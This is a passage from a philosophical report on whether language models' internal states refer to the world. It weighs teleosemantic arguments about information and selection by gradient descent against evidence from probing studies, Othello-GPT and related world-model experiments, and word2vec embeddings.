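Gurnee and Tegmark tried this on a single neuron, one of the network's many small processing units, which outputs one number. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they found a neuron whose output had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its creator followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token had to supply the decade. Then they set the neuron's output to a series of values. Changing this number alone changed the predicted decade for each of the three works they tried.

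They also switched off neurons one at a time and listed the Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. With one "space neuron" off, the model had more trouble completing "one of the tallest active volcanoes in" with "Europe". The loss rose by 1.97, which on the usual logarithmic scale means the right word became about seven times less probable. This is consistent with the neuron having to do with location. But the list for another space neuron is full of codes for tropical climates, and most of the passages for one of the time neurons concern music of the early 1990s and break off just before the name of an album. These neurons may track something narrower than place or time. Since the lists give only the ten worst passages for each neuron, they show that it matters in some contexts but not what it generally does.

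Interventions therefore provide evidence that the model uses a state, which probes cannot do. Researchers have carried out more systematic interventions on a small model trained on the board game Othello. But interventions do not establish what the state is about. If the time neuron tracked the vocabulary people use for the music of the 1970s, and not the years themselves, raising or lowering its activation would shift the predicted decade in the same way. Barenholtz recommends tests in which the usual word associations do not match the situation described, such as a description that puts a place somewhere its name and usual neighbours would not suggest. If the state followed the described location, word associations with the name could not fully explain it.

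### Which item carries the information

So far this report has used "state" for several different things. Philosophers distinguish a representation's content from its vehicle, the thing that carries the content. On a map, the ink is the vehicle and the coastline is the content. Machine-learning researchers often blur the two. An online essay, *What the hell is a representation anyway*, notes that they use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a neuron, and for something in the world that the network detects.

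A single neuron is the simplest candidate for the vehicle of a representation, and the easiest to intervene on. But networks seem to spread most features over many neurons, so Gurnee and Tegmark treat the performance of single neurons as a lower bound on how well the model represents place and time. Another candidate is a direction, meaning a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, like the one a linear probe computes. The vehicle could also be a curve or a curved surface. Using Gurnee and Tegmark's data, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) finds that the smallest Llama-2 model arranges release dates along a curve and American places on a curved surface. If that is right, no single direction is the vehicle, and pushing an activation in a straight line may take it off the curve. Finally, the vehicle could be the whole vector at the last token of a name.

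Whether we take the state to be a single direction or the whole vector affects what it could refer to. A direction that tracks latitude could represent how far north a place is, but other places share Lisbon's latitude, and nothing in the direction refers to Lisbon itself. The whole vector is a better candidate for something like a name. But it carries information about nearly everything the model associates with the word "Lisbon", from the city's football clubs to the word's spelling, so the fact that it carries information about the city does little to single out the city as what it refers to.

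Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* against looking for a single kind of representational vehicle, since a network may contain several, just as a language contains both words and sentences. This seems right, and it is compatible with the teleosemantic argument. But the argument has to be about the same vehicle throughout. If a probe finds the location of Lisbon in a whole vector, and an intervention on one neuron changes the output, the two results together don't show that any one state meets both conditions for reference.

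Some philosophers ask instead what the model as a whole is a model *of*. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that it models its training text. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, says that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic production, which its makers construct, and doesn't represent the world directly. Both views may be right without making premise 1 false, because a faithful record of what people have written about Lisbon carries information about their writing, and through it about Lisbon.

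### A premise that asks for little

Coelho Mollo and Millière call finding such informational relations "the easiest part" of their investigation because they are so common. Grindrod rejects their conclusion, but he argues about functions and does not dispute this step. It is hard to dispute on the weak definition of information, which a tree stump, a library catalogue and a table of word counts all meet. Nobody thinks the table refers to Portugal, so meeting the definition is not enough for reference.

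Hattiangadi and Schoubye are the exception in denying that training on text gives a model information about what its words refer to. If by information they mean a change in probabilities, the probing results are evidence against their claim. They could mean something stricter, such as information that would settle *which* thing a word stands for. The probing results do not show that models have such information, and premise 1 does not claim that they do. Premise 1 does fail on Dretske's definition, which requires a probability of 1, because a probe trained on the smallest Llama-2 model's activations typically misplaces locations by several hundred kilometres.

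Under the weaker definition, the activation at "Lisbon" carries information about the city and about how people write about it, probably more about the writing. A probe for latitude would succeed whether training had kept the activation because of its connection with the place or only because of its connection with the words.

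## Whether training is a kind of selection

Premise 2 is that training keeps some of a model's internal states because they carry information about the world. This is true only if training can give things selected-effects functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemanticists usually trace functions to natural selection or to "some other similar process". Language models get their parameters from gradient descent, and it is not obvious that this process is similar enough.

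### One step of gradient descent

Most of a model's parameters are weights, numbers by which the network multiplies the signals passing through it. At each step of training, the procedure measures the model's error on some examples, which is called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Finally, it moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

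new weights = old weights − rate × gradient of the loss.

The rate is a small number that the engineers choose.

Imagine a network with only two weights, w₁ and w₂. It has to predict a target y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Input 1 always equals y, while input 2 is +1 or −1 at random. The network predicts w₁ × input 1 + w₂ × input 2, and the loss is the square of the difference between y and this prediction. Averaged over all possible examples, the loss is

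(1 − w₁)² + w₂².

Both weights start at 0, so the average loss is 1. The average gradient is −2 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step along the average gradient raises w₁ to 0.2, leaves w₂ at 0 and lowers the loss to 0.64. After ten steps, w₁ is about 0.89 and w₂ is still 0.

Training makes w₁ large, but not w₂, because input 1 correlates with the target and relying on it lowers the loss. This resembles the explanation of why animals have hearts, since both explain a thing by what it does. But natural selection works on random mutations in a population of animals that reproduce. In training, the changes are directed, and there is only one network, which has no offspring.

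### Directed change

Goldstein and Levinstein regard training as a form of artificial selection. They accept that training changes weights in the direction of lower loss, whereas mutations are random. They think this difference doesn't matter to teleosemantics, because both processes optimise and therefore create a goal, along with a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

That reply is too quick, because a ball rolling into a valley also heads for a lowest point, yet it does not malfunction if it gets stuck on a ledge. A better reply is that a biological trait gets its function from the reason it spread or lasted, while random mutation explains only how it first appeared. So a teleosemanticist needs a weight to have lasted because of its effects, however it arose.

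The weight w₁ does last for that reason, since it stays large only while it is useful. If input 1 becomes as random as input 2 after the first ten steps, each further step removes a fifth of w₁, and after ten more steps it has fallen from 0.89 to about 0.10.

The first step is an exception, because w₁ was 0 and had no effect on the prediction. The procedure raised it because of what a higher value *would* do, but a selected-effects function depends on what an item did in the past. So w₁ could begin to acquire one no earlier than the second step, when its value of 0.2 was already lowering the loss.

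Real training is also less directed than the averaged step suggests, because each step uses only a small batch of examples. Suppose the two-weight network learns from one example at a time. If input 2 happens to match the target in the first example, both weights rise to 0.2. If it fails to match in the second, w₁ rises to 0.4 and w₂, a useless weight that rose by chance, falls back to 0. Engineers also normally set the initial weights at random, which adds variation at the start. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) therefore describes gradient descent as a strongly directed selective force that acts on this initial variation, strengthening the patterns of weights that reduce error and weakening others.

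### One network and no offspring

The objection that training involves no reproduction is harder to dismiss. Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, argues that a process can give things functions only if it involves copying. She imagines a beach where harder rocks take longer to wear away. The waves sort the rocks by hardness, but nobody would say that a rock's hardness is *for* resisting waves. It could be if rocks had offspring that inherited their hardness, and harder rocks had more offspring. She concludes that much human learning isn't selection. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France usually hasn't tried several rival beliefs and kept the best.

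Kingsbury also proposes necessary conditions for one thing to be a copy of another. The two must share properties, the earlier must cause the later, and the later must have some of those properties because the earlier did. Successive settings of a network's weights meet these conditions, since each is the previous setting with small adjustments. But she doesn't think the conditions are sufficient, so meeting them shows only that a network in training may be a lineage. By her standard, it does not undergo selection, because every setting has exactly one successor and so none out-reproduces another.

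Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, deny that functions require copying. On their account, an item's function is the past effect that helped it reproduce more or persist better than its rivals. They imagine a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One synapse (a connection between nerve cells) makes the rat feed when it sees something red, and another when it sees something blue. Only the first leads to food, so the rat's brain keeps that synapse and eliminates the other. The surviving synapse now has the function of causing feeding, although nothing copied it. Shea's theory, which counts learning from feedback as a source of functions, leads to a similar conclusion.

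Garson and Papineau then have to explain why the rocks' hardness has no function. One reason they give is that the rocks do not compete, since a hard rock does not make its neighbour wear away faster. Another is that natural selection can build complicated traits by adding one improvement to another, and this does not happen on the beach. They are less committed to the second reason, because some simple traits seem to have functions without being built up in this way. Dark wings spread among the peppered moths of nineteenth-century Manchester because they camouflaged the moths in a polluted city, and many would say that camouflage is their function.

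Weights are more like synapses than rocks in both respects. Suppose the small network has a third input that also always equals the target, and that its weight has already reached 1 while the other weights are 0. The network then makes no errors, so the gradient for w₁ is zero and w₁ never rises, even though input 1 is perfectly informative. In a network with many layers, improvements also build on one another, because later layers can use what earlier layers have learned to compute.

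Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that adaptation needs neither reproduction nor a population. He recasts an example from Richard Dawkins and Karen Neander as a lock with 23 lettered wheels that opens on one phrase. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to produce the phrase. If each wheel stayed put once it showed the right letter, the search would take about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock and it has no offspring.

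Arthur gives three conditions for cumulative selection. A system's features must vary at random, some of its states must last longer than others, and each state must last about as long as recent ones did. He includes neural networks among his examples. The small network clearly meets the second condition, because a training step changes w₁ by 0.2 when w₁ is 0 but by only 0.02 when w₁ is 0.9. It is less clear whether the network meets the first, because only the starting weights and the choice of training examples are random.

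On balance, the case for calling training a kind of selection is good. Kingsbury's rocks lack competition and accumulation as well as reproduction, so they do not show that the lack of reproduction is what disqualifies them. Engineers choose the loss, as breeders choose which dogs to mate, but what a weight did to lower the loss is a matter of causal history and doesn't depend on what the engineers intended.

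### Weights and activations

Training keeps weights, but Premise 2 is about internal states. These are activations, which exist only while the model is processing a text. Goldstein and Levinstein assign functions to configurations of weights but hold that the activations are what refer.

Animals have the same division. A frog inherits its fly detector, but each firing lasts only a moment. In Garson and Papineau's rat example, the brain retains the synapse, but its activity is what represents food. Premise 2 should therefore say that training selects some weights *because the activations they produce* carry information about the world.

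The way gradient descent works supports this version. If a weight w affects the loss L by helping to produce an activation a, then

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂a × ∂a/∂w.

The first factor is how strongly the loss changes with the activation, and the second is how strongly the activation changes with the weight. If the weight affects several activations, their contributions add up. When an activation makes no difference to the loss, the first factor is zero and that activation contributes nothing to any weight's update. Training therefore changes weights according to how the activations they produce affect the loss.

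This doesn't yet assign a function to any particular activation. Each activation in a large model depends on an enormous number of weights, and most weights contribute to many activations. Garson and Papineau allow a group of synapses to count as a single unit if the brain strengthens them together. The same could be true of a group of weights, but a defender of premise 2 would need to identify the group and show that training kept it because it produced that activation. Even if the whole configuration of weights has the function of lowering the loss, that is one very general function of the model, and it doesn't follow that the activation at "Lisbon" has the function of carrying information about Lisbon.

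An activation can also carry information for reasons unrelated to training. Even a network with random weights passes on some information about its input. And if a weight never affects the loss, gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value, so it persists, but not because of any effect it had.

New sentences raise another problem, because they may produce activations unlike any that occurred in training. The frog's firing today, by contrast, is of the same kind as the firings that fed its ancestors. Millikan's notion of a derived function helps. A chameleon's skin has a mechanism that evolved to match the animal's colour to its surroundings. If the chameleon sits on a shade of yellow that none of its ancestors met, its new colour still has the function of hiding it against that shade. Likewise, if training selected weights for matching activations to whatever a text describes,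 a new activation would have the function of matching what the new sentence describes. But training may have selected the weights only for matching the text itself.

A token's starting embedding is a special case because the vector itself is among the parameters that training keeps. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a consumer-based theory like Millikan's to one algorithm for producing word embeddings. He concludes that these embeddings have descriptive content, but that it consists of facts about the contexts in which words appear. If he is right, even a vector that training has selected directly may represent nothing outside language.

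*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) questions whether a history of selection can explain how representation begins. Teleosemantics explains what a state represents in a system that already uses its states to guide behaviour, but according to the objection, it cannot explain how such a system arises. In a neural network, however, training adjusts the weights that produce an activation and the weights that respond to it at the same time. The small network did not use input 1 when training began, but it did after the first step. Training required only a network that could turn signals into outputs, and such a network need not represent anything yet. The objection would still apply to anyone who thinks that *every* use of a state must come from selection.

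### Learning within a prompt

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that selection can also happen after training, without any change in the weights. A language model can often solve a new case of a task after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which GPT-3, a text-only model, had to match colour words with numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. After seeing examples only for reds, it could predict the numbers for blues.

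Coelho Mollo and Millière report one explanation from von Oswald and colleagues, who found that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can learn to carry out a form of gradient descent within a single pass through their layers. The two philosophers infer that the examples in a prompt may set a temporary goal, and that the model then selects activations that serve it. In the colour task, whether an answer is right depends on the colours themselves, so the goal would concern the world outside language.

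Whether this is selection depends on what happens inside the model. It might store temporary versions of w₁ and w₂ in its activations and adjust them from layer to layer to reduce its errors on the examples. These temporary weights would then have the same kind of history as permanent ones, only much shorter, and anyone who accepts that persistence can confer functions should accept that it can do so here too. Alternatively, the examples might only trigger a skill the model already has, which would not involve trying out alternatives and keeping the ones that work. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that researchers have proposed many explanations of in-context learning. Even if some transformers learn to do gradient descent internally, it doesn't follow that GPT-3 did so with colours.

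Derived functions give a simpler account that works either way. If pre-training selected weights for fitting activations to the task at hand, then the activations in the colour task have the function of fitting that task, just as the chameleon's skin has the function of matching the yellow. But in-context learning would then not be an independent source of functions, because what the activations are supposed to track would depend on what pre-training had selected the weights for.

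### Models without a history

If functions come from selection, a system with no history of selection has no functions. The usual test case is Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person, formed by chance. He walks and talks just as that person would, but according to teleosemantics his brain states have no content, because he has no ancestors and has never learned anything.

Coelho Mollo and Millière construct a similar case for language models, which they call Swamp LLM. Engineers set an untrained model's parameters at random, and by coincidence they all match those of a fully trained model. The two models therefore give the same probabilities for every next token. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained model's states refer to things in the world.

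Their first reason is that Swamp LLM has no causal history and therefore no causal-informational relations to the world. This is doubtful if information requires only a change in probability. A probe fitted to the trained model would predict the latitudes of cities just as accurately from Swamp LLM's activations, because the activations are identical. Premise 1 is therefore true of Swamp LLM on this weak definition, and false only if information requires a correlation that causes have produced. Their second reason is that no process of selection has given Swamp LLM's states any functions, so there is no standard by which some of its outputs are correct and others are mistakes. This reason does not depend on how one defines information.

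Copies of a trained model share its history, so they aren't Swamp LLMs. When a company loads a model onto a thousand machines, each copy has its weights because the original had them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière add that Swamp LLM could come to refer quite quickly if engineers then fine-tuned it. This can have odd results, as in the two-weight network. If w₁ happened to start at exactly 1 and w₂ at 0, the error would be zero and training would never change either weight. A teleosemanticist could say that training still kept w₁ because of its effects, since training would have corrected a weight that did worse. But that would mean training gave the network functions without changing it.

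Coelho Mollo and Millière describe another case, Lucky Pre-Training, in which a model trained only to predict the next token happens to end up with the same parameters as a model that has also been fine-tuned. They say that the lucky model's states refer only to the extent that pre-training alone can make them refer. If a state of the fine-tuned model refers only because of fine-tuning, the matching state in the lucky model does not refer, although it is the same list of numbers and has the same effects.

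Many people will find these verdicts hard to believe. Two models with the same parameters behave identically on every input. Philosophers attribute content to internal states largely to explain behaviour, and a difference in content that doesn't affect behaviour seems to explain nothing. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, call it "an arguably bad result" that teleosemantics gives no content to a creature without a history of selection.

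One reply is that two things can be exactly alike and still represent different things. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a photograph of an identical twin, which is a picture of only one twin even though it resembles both equally well. A system's history also explains why it succeeds as often as it does, which its behaviour alone does not. The trained model does well because training kept the weights that worked, while Swamp LLM does well by luck.

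These replies show that what something represents *can* depend on its past, but not that this past must involve selection, since the photograph represents one twin because of where the camera was pointing. And once Swamp LLM's weights are in place, they explain its next good answer just as well as the trained model's weights explain the same answer.

The objection weakens teleosemantics as a complete theory of reference more than it weakens the argument about language models. Premise 3 is that information together with selection is enough for reference, which leaves open whether something else could be enough too. Someone who thinks that Swamp LLM's states refer can therefore still accept that a trained model's states do. But if an unselected duplicate's states refer equally well, it is less plausible that selection makes the trained model's states refer, and some feature that the two models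 share might be a better explanation.

If the verdicts are right, examining a finished model cannot settle what its states refer to. Probes and interventions would give the same results for the fine-tuned model and its lucky duplicate, so a researcher would also need to know how each was trained.

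## Whether pre-training selects for patterns in text or for the world behind them

If the training text contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", pre-training treats "Canberra" as a wrong prediction for the last word, even though Canberra is the capital. This is because pre-training compares predictions only with the text.

The main difficulty for premise 2 in a model without fine-tuning is that pre-training may select for patterns in text rather than for the world behind them. The activation at "Lisbon" carries information about both the city and how people write about it, but only the writing determines whether a prediction succeeds. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) asks whether such activations represent things like grapefruits and governments, or only words and syntactic structures.

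### Proximate and ultimate functions

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a language model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token, and whether the model performs it depends only on language. Ultimate functions are broader goals that a model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing real events accurately. These can be world-involving, meaning that success depends on how things are outside language. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the proximate function is not enough for reference.

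Functions in biology are often nested in this way. The heart gets oxygen to the muscles by pumping blood, and the frog's eye responds to a fly by responding to light from it. Getting oxygen to the muscles and responding to flies helped the animals' ancestors survive, and selection favoured pumping blood and responding to light as means to those ends.

Pre-training keeps a weight because it lowers the loss, and the loss depends only on how well the model predicts tokens. If a model tracks cities, it does so as a means of predicting tokens, and training gives no further reward for describing the cities correctly. It is therefore misleading to call any world-involving function that pre-training creates "ultimate."

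This objection need not defeat the argument, because a means to an end can have a function of its own. A heart valve's function is to stop blood from flowing backwards, although this matters only because it helps the heart to pump. Similarly, an internal state could have the function of tracking something in the world because tracking it helped the model to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a claim of this kind by asking which ways of predicting text are the most economical.

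### The compression argument

A model could memorise the word sequences in its training data, or it could track the hidden factors that produced them, which statisticians call latent variables. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that tracking latent variables takes far fewer parameters, because people can describe any situation in an enormous number of ways, which leaves far fewer situations to track than descriptions to memorise. They conclude that training favours states that track latent variables.

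*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy world in which a walker starts at the left end of a line of five positions and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. The "text" is a list of these moves, each chosen at random from those possible at that point. There are more than 10⁴³ possible lists of 100 moves, far too many for a model to memorise. But a model that tracked which of the five positions the walker was in could always predict which moves were possible next.

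Tracking the position also lowers the loss. A model that ignores the position and gives each move a probability of 1/3 has an average loss of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. When the walker is at either end, only two moves are possible, so a model that tracks the position can give each a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. The loss measures compression because an efficient code needs about −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a proof by Delétang and colleagues that minimising the loss is equivalent to finding the most efficient way to compress the text.

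Besides memorising or tracking, a model can rely on many rules of thumb. For example, it could guess that the walker is at the left end whenever most of the recent moves went left, which saves some bits without tracking the position.

It is also unclear how strongly training favours compact solutions. The loss measures the length of the compressed text but not the size of the model that compresses it, so a large enough network could lower the loss on its training text by memorising. The argument is stronger if the network is small compared with the text and keeps being trained on new passages, as usually happens in pre-training, because general rules then help to lower the loss.

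Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to the Information Bottleneck principle, on which a network learns to keep as little of its input as it can while preserving what helps to predict the output. But the output is the next token. The walker has the same possible moves at the second, third and fourth positions, so a state that distinguished only "left end", "right end" and "neither" would predict the next move just as well as one that gave the exact position. Taken strictly, the principle implies that a network will discard any difference in the world that makes no difference to the text. (Later moves do depend on the exact position, which gives the network some reason to keep it, but a transformer can also recompute the position from the whole list at each step.)

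Suppose a model has an internal state that tracks the walker's exact position. This doesn't show that training selected the state *because* it tracks the walker. The position always equals one plus the number of rights minus the number of lefts in the list, so the state also tracks a fact about the list, and either description explains equally well why the state lowered the loss.

When a sentence in the training data is false, like the one about Sydney, training favours the text over the facts, because predicting a false sentence lowers a model's loss just as much as predicting a true one. Such cases therefore can't be ignored the way false alarms can in Papineau's example of vervet monkeys, whose "eagle" calls are nearly always set off by clouds and aeroplanes, since those false alarms did nothing to preserve the call.

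A defender can reply that errors in text often vary from writer to writer. If a thousand people measure the depth of a lake, each with a slightly different error, the true depth may predict the next report better than any earlier report does. A state that tracked the depth would then improve prediction because it tracked the depth. If all thousand had copied the same misprint, the misprint would be the better predictor. Pre-training might therefore select for tracking the world on some topics and not on others, depending on how independently people wrote about them.

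This is probably the best case for world-involving functions in pre-training, but Shea's theory counts against it. In his theory, a state's content is whatever most directly explains success, and the lake's depth explains successful predictions only because it affects what people write.

### Othello-GPT

The standard evidence that pre-training can produce states that track latent variables comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, but a transcript of the game lists only the squares where players placed discs.

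In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start of the game. They did not give it the rules or the board. They trained one version on games from human championships and another on 20 million synthetic games, in which a program chose legal moves at random.

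On new games, the model trained on synthetic games made an illegal top prediction only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy still made illegal predictions 0.02 percent of the time on test games, including those with the missing opening.

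They then used probes to look for the board state in the network. A linear probe classifying each square as black, white or empty was wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, which was a small neural network, was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time at the best layer, compared with more than 25 percent on an untrained network.

To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe decoded a board with one square changed. They compared the model's highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The model averaged 0.12 errors across 1,000 positions, against 2.68 without the intervention. It averaged 0.06, against 2.59, across another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, so memory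 of similar games can't explain this second result.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the code for a black disc changes from one turn to the next. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 percent accuracy. The researchers could change the model's moves by adding a probe's direction to its activations, with an average of 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc. The player-relative code is what one would expect if training had kept it because it helped predict legal moves, which depend on whose discs are where, not on their colours.

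The board state only partly explains the model's moves. From about the middle of a game, the model often computes the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board can be read off, so it must have another way of finding them. But changing the board state late in the game still changed its predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors on average.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the investigation with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board without supervision with up to 99 percent accuracy, and found that the models had learned very similar board features.

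Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of carrying information about the board. The case for selection is good here because the activations carry the information, the model uses it, and using it lowers the loss.

### Whether the board is outside the transcript

Li and colleagues note that it is easy to write a program that computes the board from the moves. That alone does not make the model's states about the transcript rather than the board. If a detective identifies a murderer entirely from letters, the conclusion is still about the murderer.

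The murder affected the contents of the letters, but nobody put a disc on a board in the 20 million synthetic games. The internal states of a model trained on those games therefore cannot stand in a causal-informational relation to physical boards, and so cannot refer to any. The synthetic transcripts resemble Grindrod's imagined language whose expressions refer to nothing. People did play the championship games, but the model trained on those made illegal predictions 5.17 percent of the time, and nonlinear probes for its board were wrong at least 9.4 percent of the time. The best evidence of board-tracking therefore comes from the model trained on synthetic games.

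A defender might say that the program generating the games had to track each position to choose legal moves. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) defines a world model as an internal state that approximates the latent state of the process that generates the data. By that definition, Othello-GPT has a world model, and it tracks something outside the transcript. But then its states refer, at best, to the contents of another computer's memory or to abstract positions in a game.

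Even this is uncertain, because each state can also be described as tracking a fact about the transcript. Discs never leave an Othello board, so a square is empty exactly when its token has not yet appeared (apart from the four squares filled at the start). Nanda and colleagues found that the model computes "empty" this way. The first layer passes on which moves have already occurred, and the direction for "empty" is nearly the opposite of the vector for a played move. The list of moves also determines "mine" and "yours", though in a more complicated way. Selection cannot have favoured tracking the board over tracking these facts about the list, because the two always matched in training. This indeterminacy matters for reference because one of the two candidates is text.

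Games with unreliable or incomplete transcripts would be a better test. If scorekeepers often wrote down the wrong square, later moves would still depend on the real board, so an internal state that matched the board rather than the record would lower the model's loss. Poker would also work better because a list of bets does not determine which cards the players hold.

### Good predictions from bad maps

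A model can also predict very well without tracking the state of the game. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A model that always gives every column the same probability has no information about the board, yet it suggests a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full.

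The researchers therefore tested whether a model treats two sequences alike when they lead to the same state. They trained transformers on routes between intersections in Manhattan, each written as a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and a third from random walks. The compression score below measures how consistently a model allows the same continuations after different routes to the same place, with 1 as a perfect score. The last column shows how many routes remained valid when the researchers forced random detours on the models.

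| Training routes | Top prediction is a possible turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression score | Valid routes with a detour at 1% / 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 69% / 8% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 52% / 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 99% / 100% |

The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the third model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. On the same tests, the synthetic version of Othello-GPT did well, but the championship version failed to group together most pairs of openings that lead to the same board.

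In the 2025 paper that includes the walker, Vafa and colleagues examined what a model learns easily after pre-training. They gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on a few labelled examples, and checked how it labelled other transcripts. If pre-training had led the model to generalize from boards, it should give the same label to transcripts that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to transcripts that lead to different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, their pre-trained transformer scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. The pre-trained models tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves alike, as one would expect from the Information Bottleneck principle.

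They also trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, its predictions implied strange laws of gravity that differed from one sample of solar systems to the next and never matched Newton's. These tests measure what a model learns from further training, so they don't contradict the interventions on Othello-GPT, which measure what a model already uses.

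Evidence from chess casts more doubt on whether models use the board states that probes extract from them. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 models on chess games and tested them against opponents that chose legal moves to provoke illegal replies. One model, trained by ordinary next-token prediction on 10 million random games, eventually made an illegal move in 67 percent of games against random play and 97 percent against the most effective opponent. Another opponent chose the moves that made a board probe least accurate. If the model relied on the board state that the probe extracted, these moves should have been especially likely to cause illegal replies, but they did so in only 54 percent of games, less often than random play. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the extracted board states play no causal role in most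 of their models. Their probes read only the last layer, however, so an earlier layer might still contain a board state that the model uses.

A model's states may still refer to the world despite these failures, because teleosemantics allows for misrepresentation. A tourist with a muddled idea of Manhattan's streets is still thinking about Manhattan. The failures matter to the argument because, if a model can predict almost perfectly while tracking the world badly, tracking the world may not be why training kept its states.

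### From games to ordinary text

Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training to create world-involving functions only in limited domains. They do not extend the Othello result to language in general, because ordinary text has few rigid rules behind it, while games have fixed pieces and exact rules. In their later blog post, they make the argument from pre-training "more tentatively" than the one from fine-tuning.

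In the later Manhattan and Othello tests, models trained on random sequences recovered much more of the underlying structure than those trained on purposeful ones. Expert players and efficient drivers use only a small part of what the rules or streets allow, so a model can often predict their choices from their habits. Most human writing is purposeful too, which suggests a further reason for caution about whether pre-training selects for the world behind the text. However, the transformers in these experiments were tiny compared with today's language models and learned from far narrower data.

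The taxi paper also tested large language models on logic puzzles about three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that specified the whole arrangement. But when two sets of statements allowed the same arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible. Its compression score, which measures this kind of consistency, was only 0.21. GPT-4 had been fine-tuned and dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about what pre-training does or about current models.

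Some evidence from language suggests that pre-training selects for the world behind the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite research showing that models' activations carry information about the things a passage mentions and how they are related, and that this information affects the output. If a passage says that a box held only a key and that Ann took it out, a model might track that the box is now empty. But the same state would be just as useful if the passage came from a novel and the box did not exist, because training rewards following the story in both cases.

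Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's states have contents that do not match human concepts, because its training differs so much from human learning. A modest example would be a state that groups together all Othello boards with the same legal moves. One would still have to show that such a content concerned the world.

### What word embeddings describe

Mallory concludes that word embeddings represent facts about the contexts in which words appear. According to Umeå University's notice of a talk on the project, the algorithm he analyses is word2vec, which Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013.

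Word2vec goes through a body of text and collects pairs of words that occur near each other, such as "dog" and "barked". In one common version, it also makes up pairs at random, and training teaches it to tell the real pairs from the made-up ones. Each word has one vector, u, for when it is the main word in a pair and another, v, for when it is the neighbour. The algorithm estimates the probability that a pair is real as

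P(real) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u·v)),

where u·v is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers. Suppose "dog" and "barked" turn up eight times as often among the real pairs as among the made-up ones. The best estimate is then 8/9, which requires u·v to be ln 8, or about 2.1. Training therefore pushes each product towards a value that depends only on how often the two words occur together compared with chance.

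On a consumer-based theory like Millikan's, a representation's content depends on what its consumer needed in order to succeed. Here the consumer is the step that combines the vector for "dog" with the vectors for other words to make a prediction. This step succeeded when the vector fitted the contexts in which "dog" appears, so the vector describes those contexts. Dogs affected its success only by affecting what people wrote.

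Mallory classifies these embeddings as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for simple representations that both describe a situation and direct a response. The frog's firing is one, since it indicates food and makes the tongue strike. An embedding describes a word's contexts and, presumably, directs the consumer to predict certain neighbours. Mallory also argues that embeddings are what Millikan calls iconic, because systematic changes to a vector produce corresponding changes in what it describes, much as moving a dot on a map changes the place it marks. If he is right, a map-like arrangement of vectors can still be about text. The static vectors from which Barenholtz predicted latitudes would then carry information about places but represent only the contexts in which the places' names appear.

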